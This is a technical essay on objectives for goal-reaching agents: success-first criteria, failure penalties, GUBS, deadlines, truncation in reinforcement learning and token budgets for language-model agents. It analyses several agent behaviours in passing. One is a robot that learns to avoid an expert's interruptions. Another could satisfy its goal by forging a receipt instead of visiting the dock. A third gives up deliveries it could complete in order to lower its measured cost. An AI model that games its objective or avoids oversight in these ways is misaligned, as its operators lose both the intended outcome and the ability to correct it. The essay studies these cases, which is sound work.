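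One answer is to ignore costs and maximise the probability of reaching the goal, which is the final-state utility used earlier for comparison. The agent then has no reason to hurry, as with an undiscounted reward on arrival. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) describes an agent that can reach the goal with probability 0.95, but can also wait. Waiting one step doesn't reduce that probability, so it ties with the best action. An agent that waits at every step for this reason never reaches the goal.

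Teichteil-Königsbuch's own criterion first maximises the probability of success, then, among the policies that tie, chooses the one with the lowest average cost over its successful runs. The same example shows why the order matters. Action 1 costs 1 and action 2 costs 2, and each leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a halfway state. Action 3 costs −1, a gain for the agent, but leads with probability 0.9 to a dead end, which costs nothing, and otherwise to the halfway state. From the halfway state, one more action costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability.

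| First action | Probability of success | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Action 2 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| Action 3 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 0 | infinite | none |

An agent that minimises its average cost over all runs takes action 3 and fails 95% of the time, while one that follows Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion takes action 1. The paper prints 1.85 where the table has 2.05, but this error doesn't affect the ranking.

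The example would work without the negative cost, which looks contrived because few robots are rewarded for heading towards a pit. Action 3 has a lower average cost than action 1 whenever it costs less than 1, so a cost of 0.5 would be enough. The example does require a dead end where costs stop, like the pit that ends the episode.

If costs continue in the dead ends, a discount factor γ close to 1 can make the agent choose the route least likely to trap it, but not in every problem. Teichteil-Königsbuch found that this works in some standard test problems where all dead ends cost the same, though the discount factor required wasn't known in advance. It failed in a grid where some dead ends cost more than others. Suppose one road has a 20% chance of trapping the robot where it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, and another has a 10% chance of trapping it where the cost is 3 per step. Apart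 from the trip itself, the expected costs are 0.2/(1 − γ) and 0.3/(1 − γ). The riskier road has the lower expected cost, and raising γ doesn't change that because it multiplies both numbers by the same factor. Averaging over only the successful runs removes this problem, because costs in dead ends no longer count.

It also leaves out the cost of failed runs, which an operator may care about. If two routes both succeed 90% of the time, but the robot's failed runs last 5 steps on one and 500 on the other, the criterion doesn't distinguish them. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* includes a variant that still puts success first but also counts the cost of failed runs.

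A more basic consequence of putting success strictly first is that no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Compare reaching the dock for certain in 20 steps, reaching it for certain in 30 steps, and falling into the pit. The second ranks between the other two, so the continuity axiom requires some mixture of the first and third to be exactly as good as the second. But any mixture with the slightest chance of the pit is worse than arriving in 30 steps, and one with no chance of it is better. The agent will accept any delay for any gain in reliability, however small. The loading-dock robot would take the long route even if it lasted 2,000 steps and the short one worked 99.99% of the time.

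### A finite price for giving up

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, think the right criterion depends on the consequences of failure. For climbers on Mount Everest, a dead end is death, and the paper proposes the same rule as Teichteil-Königsbuch, which is to maximize the chance of success first and then minimize cost. Its other example is someone with a ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but a cheap flight with a tight connection may be the better choice. Missing the concert only wastes the price of the ticket, so failure has a finite price, D.

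The obvious rule is to charge D when the agent enters a dead end, but it has an odd result. Suppose a state has only one action, which costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε and a dead end otherwise. The expected cost from that state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

This is more than D, so a state from which the agent might still reach the goal ranks below one from which it can't, and raising D doesn't help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state and take a penalty of D, which caps every state's expected penalty at D. Giving up is treated as an action that leads straight to the goal with a penalty of D. The problem then meets the classic assumptions, and standard planning methods can solve it.

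For the loading-dock robot, the penalty is 5 + 0.1D for the short route, 20 for the long route and D for giving up at the start. If D is below about 5.6, the robot shouldn't set out. Between 5.6 and 150 it should take the short route, and above 150 the long one.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the finite penalty for failure leads to the same policies as putting success first. Below the threshold, the success rate can be almost anything. In their example, one action has a penalty of 3 and always reaches the goal, while another has a penalty of 1 and reaches it half the time. At D = 4, both have an expected total penalty of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer certain success to a 50% chance of it.

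They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but a large enough D is often easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, most with unavoidable dead ends, D = 500 gave policies that were optimal under both criteria. Finding them was at least ten times faster than solving the success-first problem directly.

### A goal bonus that outweighs any cost

A guess for D that works on 21 problems can fail on the next. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that for any fixed D there is a problem in which a policy with a lower chance of success ranks higher. At D = 500, the robot's short route costs 55, so it ranks above the certain long route once the long route takes more than 55 steps. The paper proves the same for any fixed discount factor. For example, a risky action might cost 1 and have a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, where every step costs 1 forever. At γ = 0.99, its discounted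 cost is 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9, so it ranks above a certain success that costs 11.

These theorems rely on problems in which the total step penalty can be arbitrarily large. In the work described in the previous section, Adalat and colleagues could guarantee a success rate from the discount factor alone because they assumed a time limit. A time limit also gives a similar bound for penalties. If episodes last at most H steps and every failed run incurs an extra penalty D, a policy can save at most H in step penalties, so the best-scoring policy's success rate is at most H/D below that of the most reliable policy. With a limit of 50 steps and D = 1,000, that is 5 percentage points.

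Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion that works without a limit on costs and still allows trade-offs. They illustrate the need with the *river problem*. A person must cross a river with a waterfall downstream. They can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge, or walk some distance upstream and swim. Each stroke has a 20% chance that the current carries them downstream, so the further they walk before swimming, the smaller the risk of going over the waterfall. If success takes strict priority, they must walk all the way to the bridge, even if swimming from halfway is almost perfectly safe.

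Their criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives a run the score

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if not

Here C is the total cost of the run, and K is a bonus for reaching the goal. The function u decreases as C rises but stays between a lower and an upper limit. If K is larger than the distance between these limits, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, because a success scores at least the lower limit plus K and a failure scores at most the upper limit.

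This is a ranking of single runs, and it doesn't imply that the more reliable policy always wins. For policies, Freire and Delgado prove a weaker guarantee. If the limits of u are 0 and 1, a policy with success probability p′ can rank above one with a higher probability p only if

p′ / p > K / (1 + K)

At K = 1, an agent that could be certain of success will never accept less than a 50% chance. At K = 9, the ratio must exceed 0.9, so the loading-dock robot takes the long route however long it is. No fixed value of K, D or γ preserves the highest success probability in every problem. The advantage of GUBS is that K limits the loss in success probability in advance, whatever the costs.

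Freire and Delgado use u(C) = e^(−0.1C) in their experiments. When each step costs 1, this is a discount factor of about 0.905 raised to the number of steps. If costs never stop in a dead end, failed runs score 0, and the average score of a policy is

discounted value + K × probability of success

GUBS with this u therefore adds the discounted objective from the previous section to the plain probability of success, and K sets their relative weight. For the robot, the long route ranks first once K exceeds about 4.1.

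They tested GUBS on a simulated river 5 squares wide and 100 long, where crossing by the bridge cost 201. With K = 1, the agent's chance of success was above 96% for each of three strengths of current, well above the guaranteed 50%. With the strongest current, though, GUBS had a lower success rate than a finite penalty or ordinary discounting at the same average cost. Values below 0.1 in the exponent reduced this disadvantage, which fits the earlier finding that a heavy discount favours unpredictable arrival times.

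### Why the agent must remember what it has spent

An agent that follows GUBS may have to act differently in the same place depending on how much the run has cost so far. Suppose K = 2 and the robot reaches the fork between its two routes after some driving.

| Steps already taken | Score, short route | Score, long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.346 | 2.135 | short |
| 7 | 2.071 | 2.067 | short |
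| 8 | 2.045 | 2.061 | long |
| 20 | 1.874 | 2.018 | long |

Speed matters less as the steps add up, because u flattens out, while the bonus for reaching the dock stays the same. A robot that is already late has little to gain by hurrying, so it should avoid risking failure to save time.

With plain step penalties, the robot wouldn't need this memory, because each step subtracts 1 regardless of what came before. But the total of these penalties can grow without limit, so no fixed bonus could outweigh every possible total. If the total is capped, later steps must count for less than earlier ones, and the robot then has to know how many steps it has already taken.

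Adding the accumulated cost to the state is enough to make the objective depend only on the final state. Two robots at the same dock with different accumulated costs are then in different states. Freire and Delgado reward each step with the change in u and arrival with K. The changes in u telescope, as described earlier, to u of the total cost plus a constant, so the total reward depends only on the final augmented state.

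The augmented problem can be very large, because accumulated cost has no upper limit. For the exponential u, Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, prove that the agent can stop counting beyond a certain accumulated cost, because the best policy then no longer changes and puts the probability of success strictly first. For the robot at the fork, that point comes at 8 steps. Storing an exact solution can still take a lot of memory, but Freire and colleagues found that approximate policies could save space with a small loss in performance.

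### Choosing the success rate directly

An operator may find it easier to state an acceptable success rate than a bonus or a penalty. If some policy is certain to reach the goal, the GUBS guarantee already converts a success rate into a bonus. When the limits of u are 0 and 1, setting K = τ/(1 − τ) ensures a success rate of at least τ, so K is 19 for a rate of 95%. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a similar formula for problems with unavoidable dead ends, which gives a goal reward large enough that the best policy meets the chosen success rate. On an aircraft-routing problem and a standard planning benchmark, the paper's method had a much lower expected cost than one that puts success strictly first. It also avoided a bias towards failure that the paper reports in methods with a free option to give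 up.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) treat the success rate as a hard constraint in a companion paper, *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*. The operator sets a minimum success rate, and the planner minimises the average cost of successful runs subject to it. They prove that the best policy again depends on the accumulated cost, and that it may have to be a random mixture of two policies.

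Suppose a door on the robot's only route jams 10% of the time. The trip takes 10 steps if the door opens and 100 if it jams. A robot that always carries on succeeds every time and takes 19 steps on average. A robot that gives up whenever the door jams succeeds 90% of the time, and its successful runs take only 10 steps. If the operator requires a 95% success rate, the best the robot can do is choose between these two policies by tossing a coin before it sets out. Its successful runs then take 14.7 steps on average.

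The robot in this example lowers its average cost by abandoning deliveries it could have completed, because failed runs don't count towards the average. An operator who sets a minimum success rate of 95% because some failures are unavoidable may therefore get a robot that abandons 5% of its deliveries even though it could complete them.

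## Time limits and deadlines

In earlier examples, a time limit determined the penalty for a failure or capped the bias from discounting. A limit can also be part of the goal. Suppose a truck leaves the loading dock at step H and the robot has to be there by then. If H is between 5 and 19, the robot should take the short route because only that route can succeed. If H is 20 or more, it should take the long one. A limit may also be only a training convenience, where the arrival time doesn't matter but the designer ends each episode at step H and starts another.

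A time limit that is part of the goal rewards arriving in time but not arriving early, whereas a discount rewards speed throughout. Soft deadlines fall in between. *Utility-Directed Planning* describes goals that keep their full value until the deadline and lose value after it.

| Reward for reaching the dock | At step 5 | At step 20 | At step 49 | At step 51 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
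| Hard limit of 50 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | long |
| Discount factor of 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.60 | short |
| Soft deadline: full value until step 10, then 0.01 less per step | 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.59 | tie |

A hard limit passes the pair test if the episode ends when time runs out, because a late robot is then still on the warehouse floor. The objective fails the test if the episode continues after the truck has left, because an early robot that scores 1 and a late one that scores 0 can both finish at the dock.

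### Goals with a time built in

Researchers in automated planning discussed this problem in the 1990s. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) looked at 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences and found that 55 defined success by what is true when the plan ends. That definition leaves out goals such as keeping a room between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. It also leaves out getting one thing done by noon and another by midnight, since a plan can't end at both times.

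Haddawy and Hanks had earlier shown how restrictive the definition is. Choosing the plan most likely to succeed is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if utility has just two values, one for every history that ends with the goal met and a lower one for every other history. A discounted reward on arrival has more than two values, so it can favour the loading-dock robot's less reliable route.

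Their own model splits a goal into what the agent should achieve and when. For a goal with a deadline, the utility of a history is

U = k_d u(a_d) + … + k_h u(a_h)

Here a_i is what the agent achieves at time i, u is its value, and k_i is the weight given to achieving it at that time. Achievements count only from time d until time h. In one example, a warehouse needs tomatoes from 8 a.m. The weight is 0.1 for each hour up to noon, then drops to 0.077 at 1 p.m. and shrinks steadily to 0.006 at midnight.

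The sum assumes that the value of a delivery doesn't depend on earlier ones. If the warehouse needs only 100 tons, a delivery at 7 p.m. is worthless if 100 tons have already arrived. Haddawy and Hanks keep the sum by counting only the tons that don't take the total past 100, so what counts as an achievement at 7 p.m. depends on earlier deliveries.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, define a goal more generally, as something the agent weakly prefers having to not having, all else being equal. Their outcomes can be either the state at the end of a plan or the whole history. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it gets them can differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are, or whether it slipped on a peel. Some of these outcomes may be worse for the monkey than some in which it has no bananas.

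Under this definition, the goal "reach the dock" means that arriving is at least as good as not arriving when everything else is the same. The robot's two routes also differ in length and risk, so the goal alone isn't enough to rank them. An agent can have this goal whether it discounts future rewards, is penalized for each step, has a deadline or is indifferent to time.

Wellman and Doyle also criticise an approach in Haddawy and Hanks's earlier work that limits how much utility can vary among outcomes that meet the goal, and among those that don't. They object that when an agent has several goals, differences in other things it cares about can exceed any fixed limit. The goal bonus in GUBS relies on a similar limit.

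### Why the best action depends on the time left

With a hard limit, the right action in a given place can change as time runs out. If the robot reaches the fork between its two routes with 20 steps left, it should take the long, safe route, but with 12 steps left it should take the short, riskier one because the safe route can no longer succeed. A robot with a deadline therefore takes more risks when it is late. Under GUBS, the robot became more cautious when it was late because it had little left to gain from speed.

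Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a car stuck in a slow queue. At each step, the driver can wait or overtake. Waiting moves the car forward one slot half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, leaves it where it is 10% of the time, and causes a crash 10% of the time. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

The best choices can be worked out backwards from the last step. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, waiting succeeds half the time and overtaking 80% of the time, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, a driver who waits has a 50% chance of getting out now and otherwise faces the one-step case, which makes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the driver should wait. Repeating the calculation for more steps, and then for a car two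 slots away, gives these chances of reaching the exit:

| Steps left | One slot away: wait | One slot away: overtake | Two slots away: wait | Two slots away: overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | **0.800** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | **0.900** | 0.880 | 0.400 | **0.640** |
| 3 | **0.950** | 0.890 | 0.770 | **0.784** |
| 4 | **0.975** | 0.895 | **0.867** | 0.838 |

A driver one slot from the exit should overtake only on the last step. A driver two slots away should overtake when two or three steps remain and wait when four remain.

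The claim that a limit doesn't reward speed until it binds is true of the robot, whose travel times are fixed. But when travel times are uncertain, any delay can make the agent late, so a spare step always has some value. In the table, when the agent is one slot from the exit, a second step adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, a third adds 5 and a fourth adds 2.5.

A driver who can't see the clock has to follow the same rule at every step. If the driver is one slot from the exit with three steps left, always waiting succeeds 87.5% of the time and always overtaking succeeds 88.8%. Choosing between the two by coin toss at each step succeeds about 90% of the time, but a driver who can see the clock succeeds 95% of the time. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a queue of nine slots. The agent that saw the remaining time learned to adapt to it, while the agents that didn't see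 it settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random starting point of training.

Lack of a clock can hurt an agent more than that. In another of their examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 point at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, an agent with a clock waits for nine steps, jumps on the tenth and scores 1, while the best strategy for an agent without one is never to jump, which scores 0.

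The standard remedy is to let the agent observe the time. Adalat and colleagues do this for objectives written in logic by combining the state of the environment, a monitor that records progress towards the objective, and the number of steps so far into a single state. For "reach the dock without touching a shelf", the monitor needs to record only whether the robot has reached the dock and whether it has touched a shelf. They prove that rules that depend only on this combined state can achieve the same success probabilities as the agents' original strategies. However, adding the monitor and the step count makes the problem larger. With 400 positions, 3 monitor states and a limit of 50 steps, the problem has 400 × 3 × 51 = 61,200 combined states.

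Elapsed time is enough if the limit is always the same. If it varies between episodes, the agent needs to know the time remaining.

### Limits used only for training

Designers often cut episodes short for reasons unrelated to the task. Restarting the agent in new places gives it more varied experience and keeps it from going round in circles. Whether the cut-off becomes part of the objective depends on how the learning program handles the last step.

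Many programs learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return still to come from each state. After each step, they move the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target:

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. When an episode terminates, nothing follows, so the target is just the reward. When a training limit truncates an episode, the task would have continued, so the target should still include the value of the next state. If the program leaves that value out, the agent learns that nothing comes after the cut-off.

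Suppose the robot has no deadline and γ is 1, but the designer cuts off every episode at step 15. On the long route, the robot is 5 steps from the dock at that step and certain to get there, so its position is worth 1. If the program treats the cut-off as a real end, it values that position at 0. The long route then looks worthless, so the robot takes the short one. The designer has unintentionally trained the robot to reach the dock within 15 steps.

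Even with the correct target, if every episode begins at the usual starting point, the robot never reaches the end of the long route and can't learn the value of the last few positions. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting state enough for the agent to explore everything it needs to.

A cut-off that counts as a real end looks like a random breakdown to an agent without a clock. If a cut-off comes once in 50 steps wherever the robot is, it has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.98, which is low enough to make the short route better. The apparent risk of a breakdown also depends on what the agent does. An agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode sees one ending there every T steps, while an agent that always leaves sees none.

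Pardo and colleagues compared the possible treatments on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1 point, and episodes lasted at most three steps.

- The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The agent that treated the limit as truncation always headed for the larger reward, however far away it was.
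- The agent that had no clock and treated the limit as a real end headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive in time.

The first agent learned to do well within three steps and the second learned to do well with no time limit, so each was right for a different task.

The same difference appeared with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. With a 300-step limit and a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When Pardo and colleagues instead treated the limit as truncation, the robot learned from 200-step episodes to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

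Pardo and colleagues also tested giving agents a clock on 19 standard control tasks. The clock improved performance and stability, especially without discounting, where training often failed badly if the agent had no clock. Still, agents without a clock often did fairly well. The researchers suggest several reasons, including limits so long that agents rarely reach them, observations that reveal the time, and discounting heavy enough to hide the effect of the missing clock.

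### How current software handles cut-offs

Gym, a standard and widely used library of training environments, made this mistake easy for years by sending one signal, "done", for every kind of ending. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users treated all endings alike. In July 2022, the Foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a popular learning method, and found that only one handled the difference correctly. Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, therefore send two separate signals, "terminated" and "truncated".

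The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tells users to leave out the next state's value only after termination. It counts a time limit as termination if the limit is part of the task, and says the agent must then be able to observe the remaining time. A 50-step limit may or may not be part of the task, so the designer still has to decide which it is.

Research software now routinely distinguishes termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library that speeds up these calculations, uses a next-state value of zero after termination and a supplied estimate after truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the same treatment standard practice. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past their nominal limit until the rewards it ignores are negligible. If rewards are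 at most 1 and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps bring the discounted total of those rewards below 1.

Treating an interruption as the real end of an episode can affect what an agent learns to avoid. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can stop a robot mid-episode. When the program treated these stops as real ends, the robot learned to avoid them even though the reward in that phase of training was always zero, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's method treats the stops as truncation instead.

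### Budgets for language-model agents

Language-model agents often have to work within a budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software. The budget works like a deadline, except that some actions can use much more of it than others. A long chain of reasoning may improve the answer but leave too little of the budget for the rest of the task.

In a simple simulation in *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose one of five ways of thinking about a problem, and the slower ones were more accurate. An agent trained as if thinking took no time chose the slowest in 94% of episodes. When thinking did take time, it missed the deadline in 79% of episodes and succeeded in 16%. An agent trained with a running clock never missed the deadline and succeeded in 47%.

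Li and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-8B, on hard math problems. Each prompt gave a budget of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. One version earned a reward for any correct answer within a fixed cap of 8,000 tokens, while the other earned a reward only if the correct answer came within the budget in the prompt.

| Reward for | Average tokens, budget of 1,000 | Average tokens, budget of 8,000 | Correct within 1,000 | Correct within 8,000 |
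|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,892 | 2,413 | 28.4% | 79.5% |
| Correct answers within the budget | 421 | 1,409 | 73.3% | 78.4% |

The second version learned to adjust its reasoning to the budget and lost little accuracy. It also used far fewer tokens than it was allowed, although its reward was no higher for using fewer within the budget. This may be because a single model was trained on all the budgets, so what it learned under the tightest one carried over to the others.

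In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They told the agent its total and remaining budget at every turn and used no discounting, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget. In one version, called Gate, the agent earned 1 for completing the task within the budget and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 10 steps, finishing in 3 earned the same reward as finishing in 10.

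Showing the model its budget wasn't enough. With 36 steps, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within the budget. Training on task success alone helped, but the model still used about the same number of steps whatever its budget. With Gate, the model made more app calls per step when it had fewer steps. In episodes that stayed within the budget, it averaged about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The model trained on task success alone made about one call per step regardless of budget.

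Lamb and colleagues also tried a version that gave −1 for overspending. That ranks failing within the budget above succeeding just outside it, so an agent near its limit has a reason to give up. The agent generally kept to its budget more often, but its rate of success within the budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 for Gate.

Stopping training runs when they reach the budget also did worse than Gate, by an average of 7.6 points. Both methods reward only success within the budget, but Gate lets an overspending run continue and then gives it a reward of 0. The agent can therefore learn from what it did after the money ran out, though the extra steps make training slower.

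How a model learns about the time left also matters. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested language models in negotiations with a real-time deadline. Telling the models how much time remained often improved their results, but repeating the original deadline at each turn didn't consistently help. The models performed nearly perfectly when the limit was on turns instead of minutes, so a lack of negotiating skill doesn't explain their worse results under real-time deadlines.

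An agent can know its remaining budget without knowing how much it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed unfinished runs to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, and asked how much more each run would use or whether it was bound to fail. On all four kinds of task, every model underestimated the remaining use more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time when 60% of the budget had been used, and they usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping a run when the model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

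## Rewriting the objective as a utility over states

Discounts, step penalties, deadlines and any-time success all made the robot's score depend on more than where it ended up. Someone who thinks that goal-reaching agents value only states can reply that this dependence is an illusion, because the examples described the state too coarsely. They can develop this reply either by adding a record of the past to the state or by treating the discount as a risk that the episode stops early.

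### Adding a record to the state

The any-time rule needs only the extra bit mentioned earlier, which turns on when the robot first touches the dock. If the robot also gets 0.1 for ending at the charger, the final state still determines the score: 1.1 for "charger, bit on", 0.1 for "charger, bit off" and 1 for "dock, bit on".

To write a discounted reward on arrival as a utility over states, the state must include a clock. At γ = 0.99, the utility is 0.951 for "dock, clock at 5", 0.818 for "dock, clock at 20" and 0 for the pit at any time. The short route is then worth 0.856 and the long route 0.818, as before. This works because the episode ends on arrival, which stops the clock. If every episode ran for 50 steps, the clock would show 50 at the end whichever route the robot took, so the state would need a stopwatch that stops when the robot reaches the dock.

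In the smallest record that works, two histories that have brought the robot to the same spot share an entry if every continuation would give both the same final score. Otherwise, they need separate entries. The table applies this rule to episodes of up to 50 steps. The last column leaves out any change in behaviour as the 50-step limit approaches.

| What the robot scores | Record | Possible values | Does the best action depend on the record? |
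|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being at the dock at the end | none | 1 | no |
| 1 for touching the dock at any time | one bit | 2 | yes |
| 1 for touching the dock and never touching a shelf | three-way monitor | 3 | yes |
| 1 for ten steps in a row at the dock | counter that stops at 10 | 11 | yes |
| 1 for reaching the dock by step 20, in episodes that continue | clock until step 20, then "in time" or "late" | 22 | yes |
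| γ^T on arrival, where the episode ends | clock | 51 | no |
| −1 per step until arrival, where the episode ends | clock | 51 | no |
| A goal bonus plus a nonlinear function of total cost, as in GUBS | running total | 51 if each step costs 1 | yes |
| 1 per step at the dock, discounted at 0.99 | running total and clock | about 10¹⁵ | no |
| An arbitrary utility over histories | the whole history | over 10³⁰ with four actions | usually |

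The number of variables in a record is a poor measure of its size. The discounted total for time at the dock is a single number, but at γ = 0.99 every pattern of visits gives a different total. If two different patterns gave the same total, subtracting one total from the other would make 0.99 a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only non-zero rational roots such a polynomial can have are 1 and −1. The total therefore encodes every step at which the robot was at the dock, and over 50 steps it can take 2⁵⁰ different values.

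In the rows marked "no", the record affects the score but not which choice is best. With a discount, for example, the time already spent reduces the value of every option by the same factor, like the shared corridor in the earlier example, so the robot can follow the best policy without a clock. The rewritten utility then refers to something the robot need not observe or remember. With the any-time rule, by contrast, the robot must know whether it has already touched the dock to decide whether to leave for the charger.

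For richer tasks, software can build the record from a logical description of the task. The monitor that Adalat and colleagues add to the state is built this way. It is an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In the worst case, the time to build it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the description, but existing tools take milliseconds for the simple descriptions people usually write.

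A condition that is short to describe can still require a large record of the past. Suppose the robot must have been in a certain aisle exactly 10 steps before the episode ends, and the episode can end at any step. The automaton has to track whether the robot was in the aisle at each of the last 10 steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. If every episode ends at step 50, a clock and one bit recording whether the robot was in the aisle at step 40 are enough.

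### When the record is too large to mean anything

If the state can include the entire history, we can rewrite every utility over histories as a utility over final states. This includes Shah's construction, which gives the highest score to a robot that twitches on the floor. So we learn nothing about an objective from being able to rewrite it this way. The rewriting is informative only if the state's record of the history is small, or if there is a reason to include that record other than making the new utility match the original scores.

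Some records pass the second test easily. If a truck leaves the dock at step 20, a person describing the warehouse at the end of the day would mention whether the package was on the truck, so a utility of 1 for "package on the truck" captures the deadline without a clock. A discount can also have a physical counterpart. If the robot is carrying ice that melts by 1% per step, the fraction that reaches the dock is 0.99^T, and a robot that values delivered ice has a final-state utility that favours speed. Bricks don't melt, so if the robot is carrying them, the only thing in the warehouse that corresponds to the discount is the clock that the theorist added.

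Using a physical record can also change what the agent has reason to do. Suppose a scanner at the dock prints a receipt whenever the robot arrives, and the robot's utility is 1 if a receipt exists at the end. If the robot can also print a receipt from a control panel 3 steps away, it should go to the panel and ignore the dock. The robot can't bypass the dock this way with the bit in the augmented state, because by definition only touching the dock turns the bit on. But the bit is a fact about the past that the warehouse may not preserve. A physical record lets the designer define utility over the warehouse's final state and still require a real visit, but only if the robot can't tamper with the record.

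The same problem arises for agents in general, because memories and clocks are part of the world. That is why Ngo's traveller never returned to the same state. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* also describes a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Accepting the second offer leads to a state in which the person has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. No coherence axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about that memory, even though we would normally call the person's choices inconsistent.

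On this view, the real world always contains a record of some kind, so the pair test never finds two histories with the same final state. Ngo considers the objection that the laws of physics are reversible, so that the present state of the universe in principle determines everything that happened before. He sets it aside because expectations about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics, and because, if the objection holds, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories. The claim about states rules something out only if we group states by the features that matter to us and ignore the rest. Those features would normally include a robot's position and load. They would include the exact step at which it arrived only if somebody cares about that, and whether anybody does is the question the rewriting was supposed to answer.

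### Discounting as a chance that the episode stops

The other rewriting adds nothing to the robot's state and builds on the random breakdown mentioned earlier. Suppose that before every step, including the first, the episode stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot is doing. Let N be the number of steps completed when it stops. The episode has to survive n checks and then fail one, so

P(N = n) = (1 − γ)γⁿ

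This is a geometric distribution. The chance that the robot is at the dock when the episode stops is the sum, over every possible stopping time, of the chance of stopping then times the chance of being at the dock then:

P(at the dock at step N) = (1 − γ) × Σ γⁿ P(at the dock at step n)

The weights (1 − γ)γⁿ add up to 1, so the right-hand side is the share of time the robot spends at the dock, with earlier steps counting for more. Researchers call this the *discounted occupancy* of the dock. It equals the probability that the robot is at the dock at a stopping time drawn at random with these weights.

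If the dock is absorbing, a robot that arrives at step T is there at every later step too, and the sum simplifies:

(1 − γ)(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) = γ^T

The same result follows from the random stopping process. The robot is at the dock when the episode stops if and only if the episode continues past the first T checks, and this happens with probability γ^T. Averaging over runs gives E[γ^T × 1{success}], which is the expected discounted reward on arrival.

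For the robot at γ = 0.99, the chances of each final state are:

| Where the robot is when the episode stops | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Pit | 9.5% | 0% |
| Warehouse floor | 4.9% | 18.2% |

Discounted goal reaching is a utility over the agent's state at a random final date that it cannot influence. A robot that values the dock at 1 and everything else at 0 should take the short route, because on the long one it is more likely to still be on the floor when that date arrives. Pausing raises the same risk. This is the best argument that the dependence on arrival time is only apparent, since the utility needs no clock, no memory and no special treatment of speed.

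*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) traces the link between discounting and random stopping to a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. Because of this link, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes discounted problems as finite, and says that people often mistake them for infinite ones.

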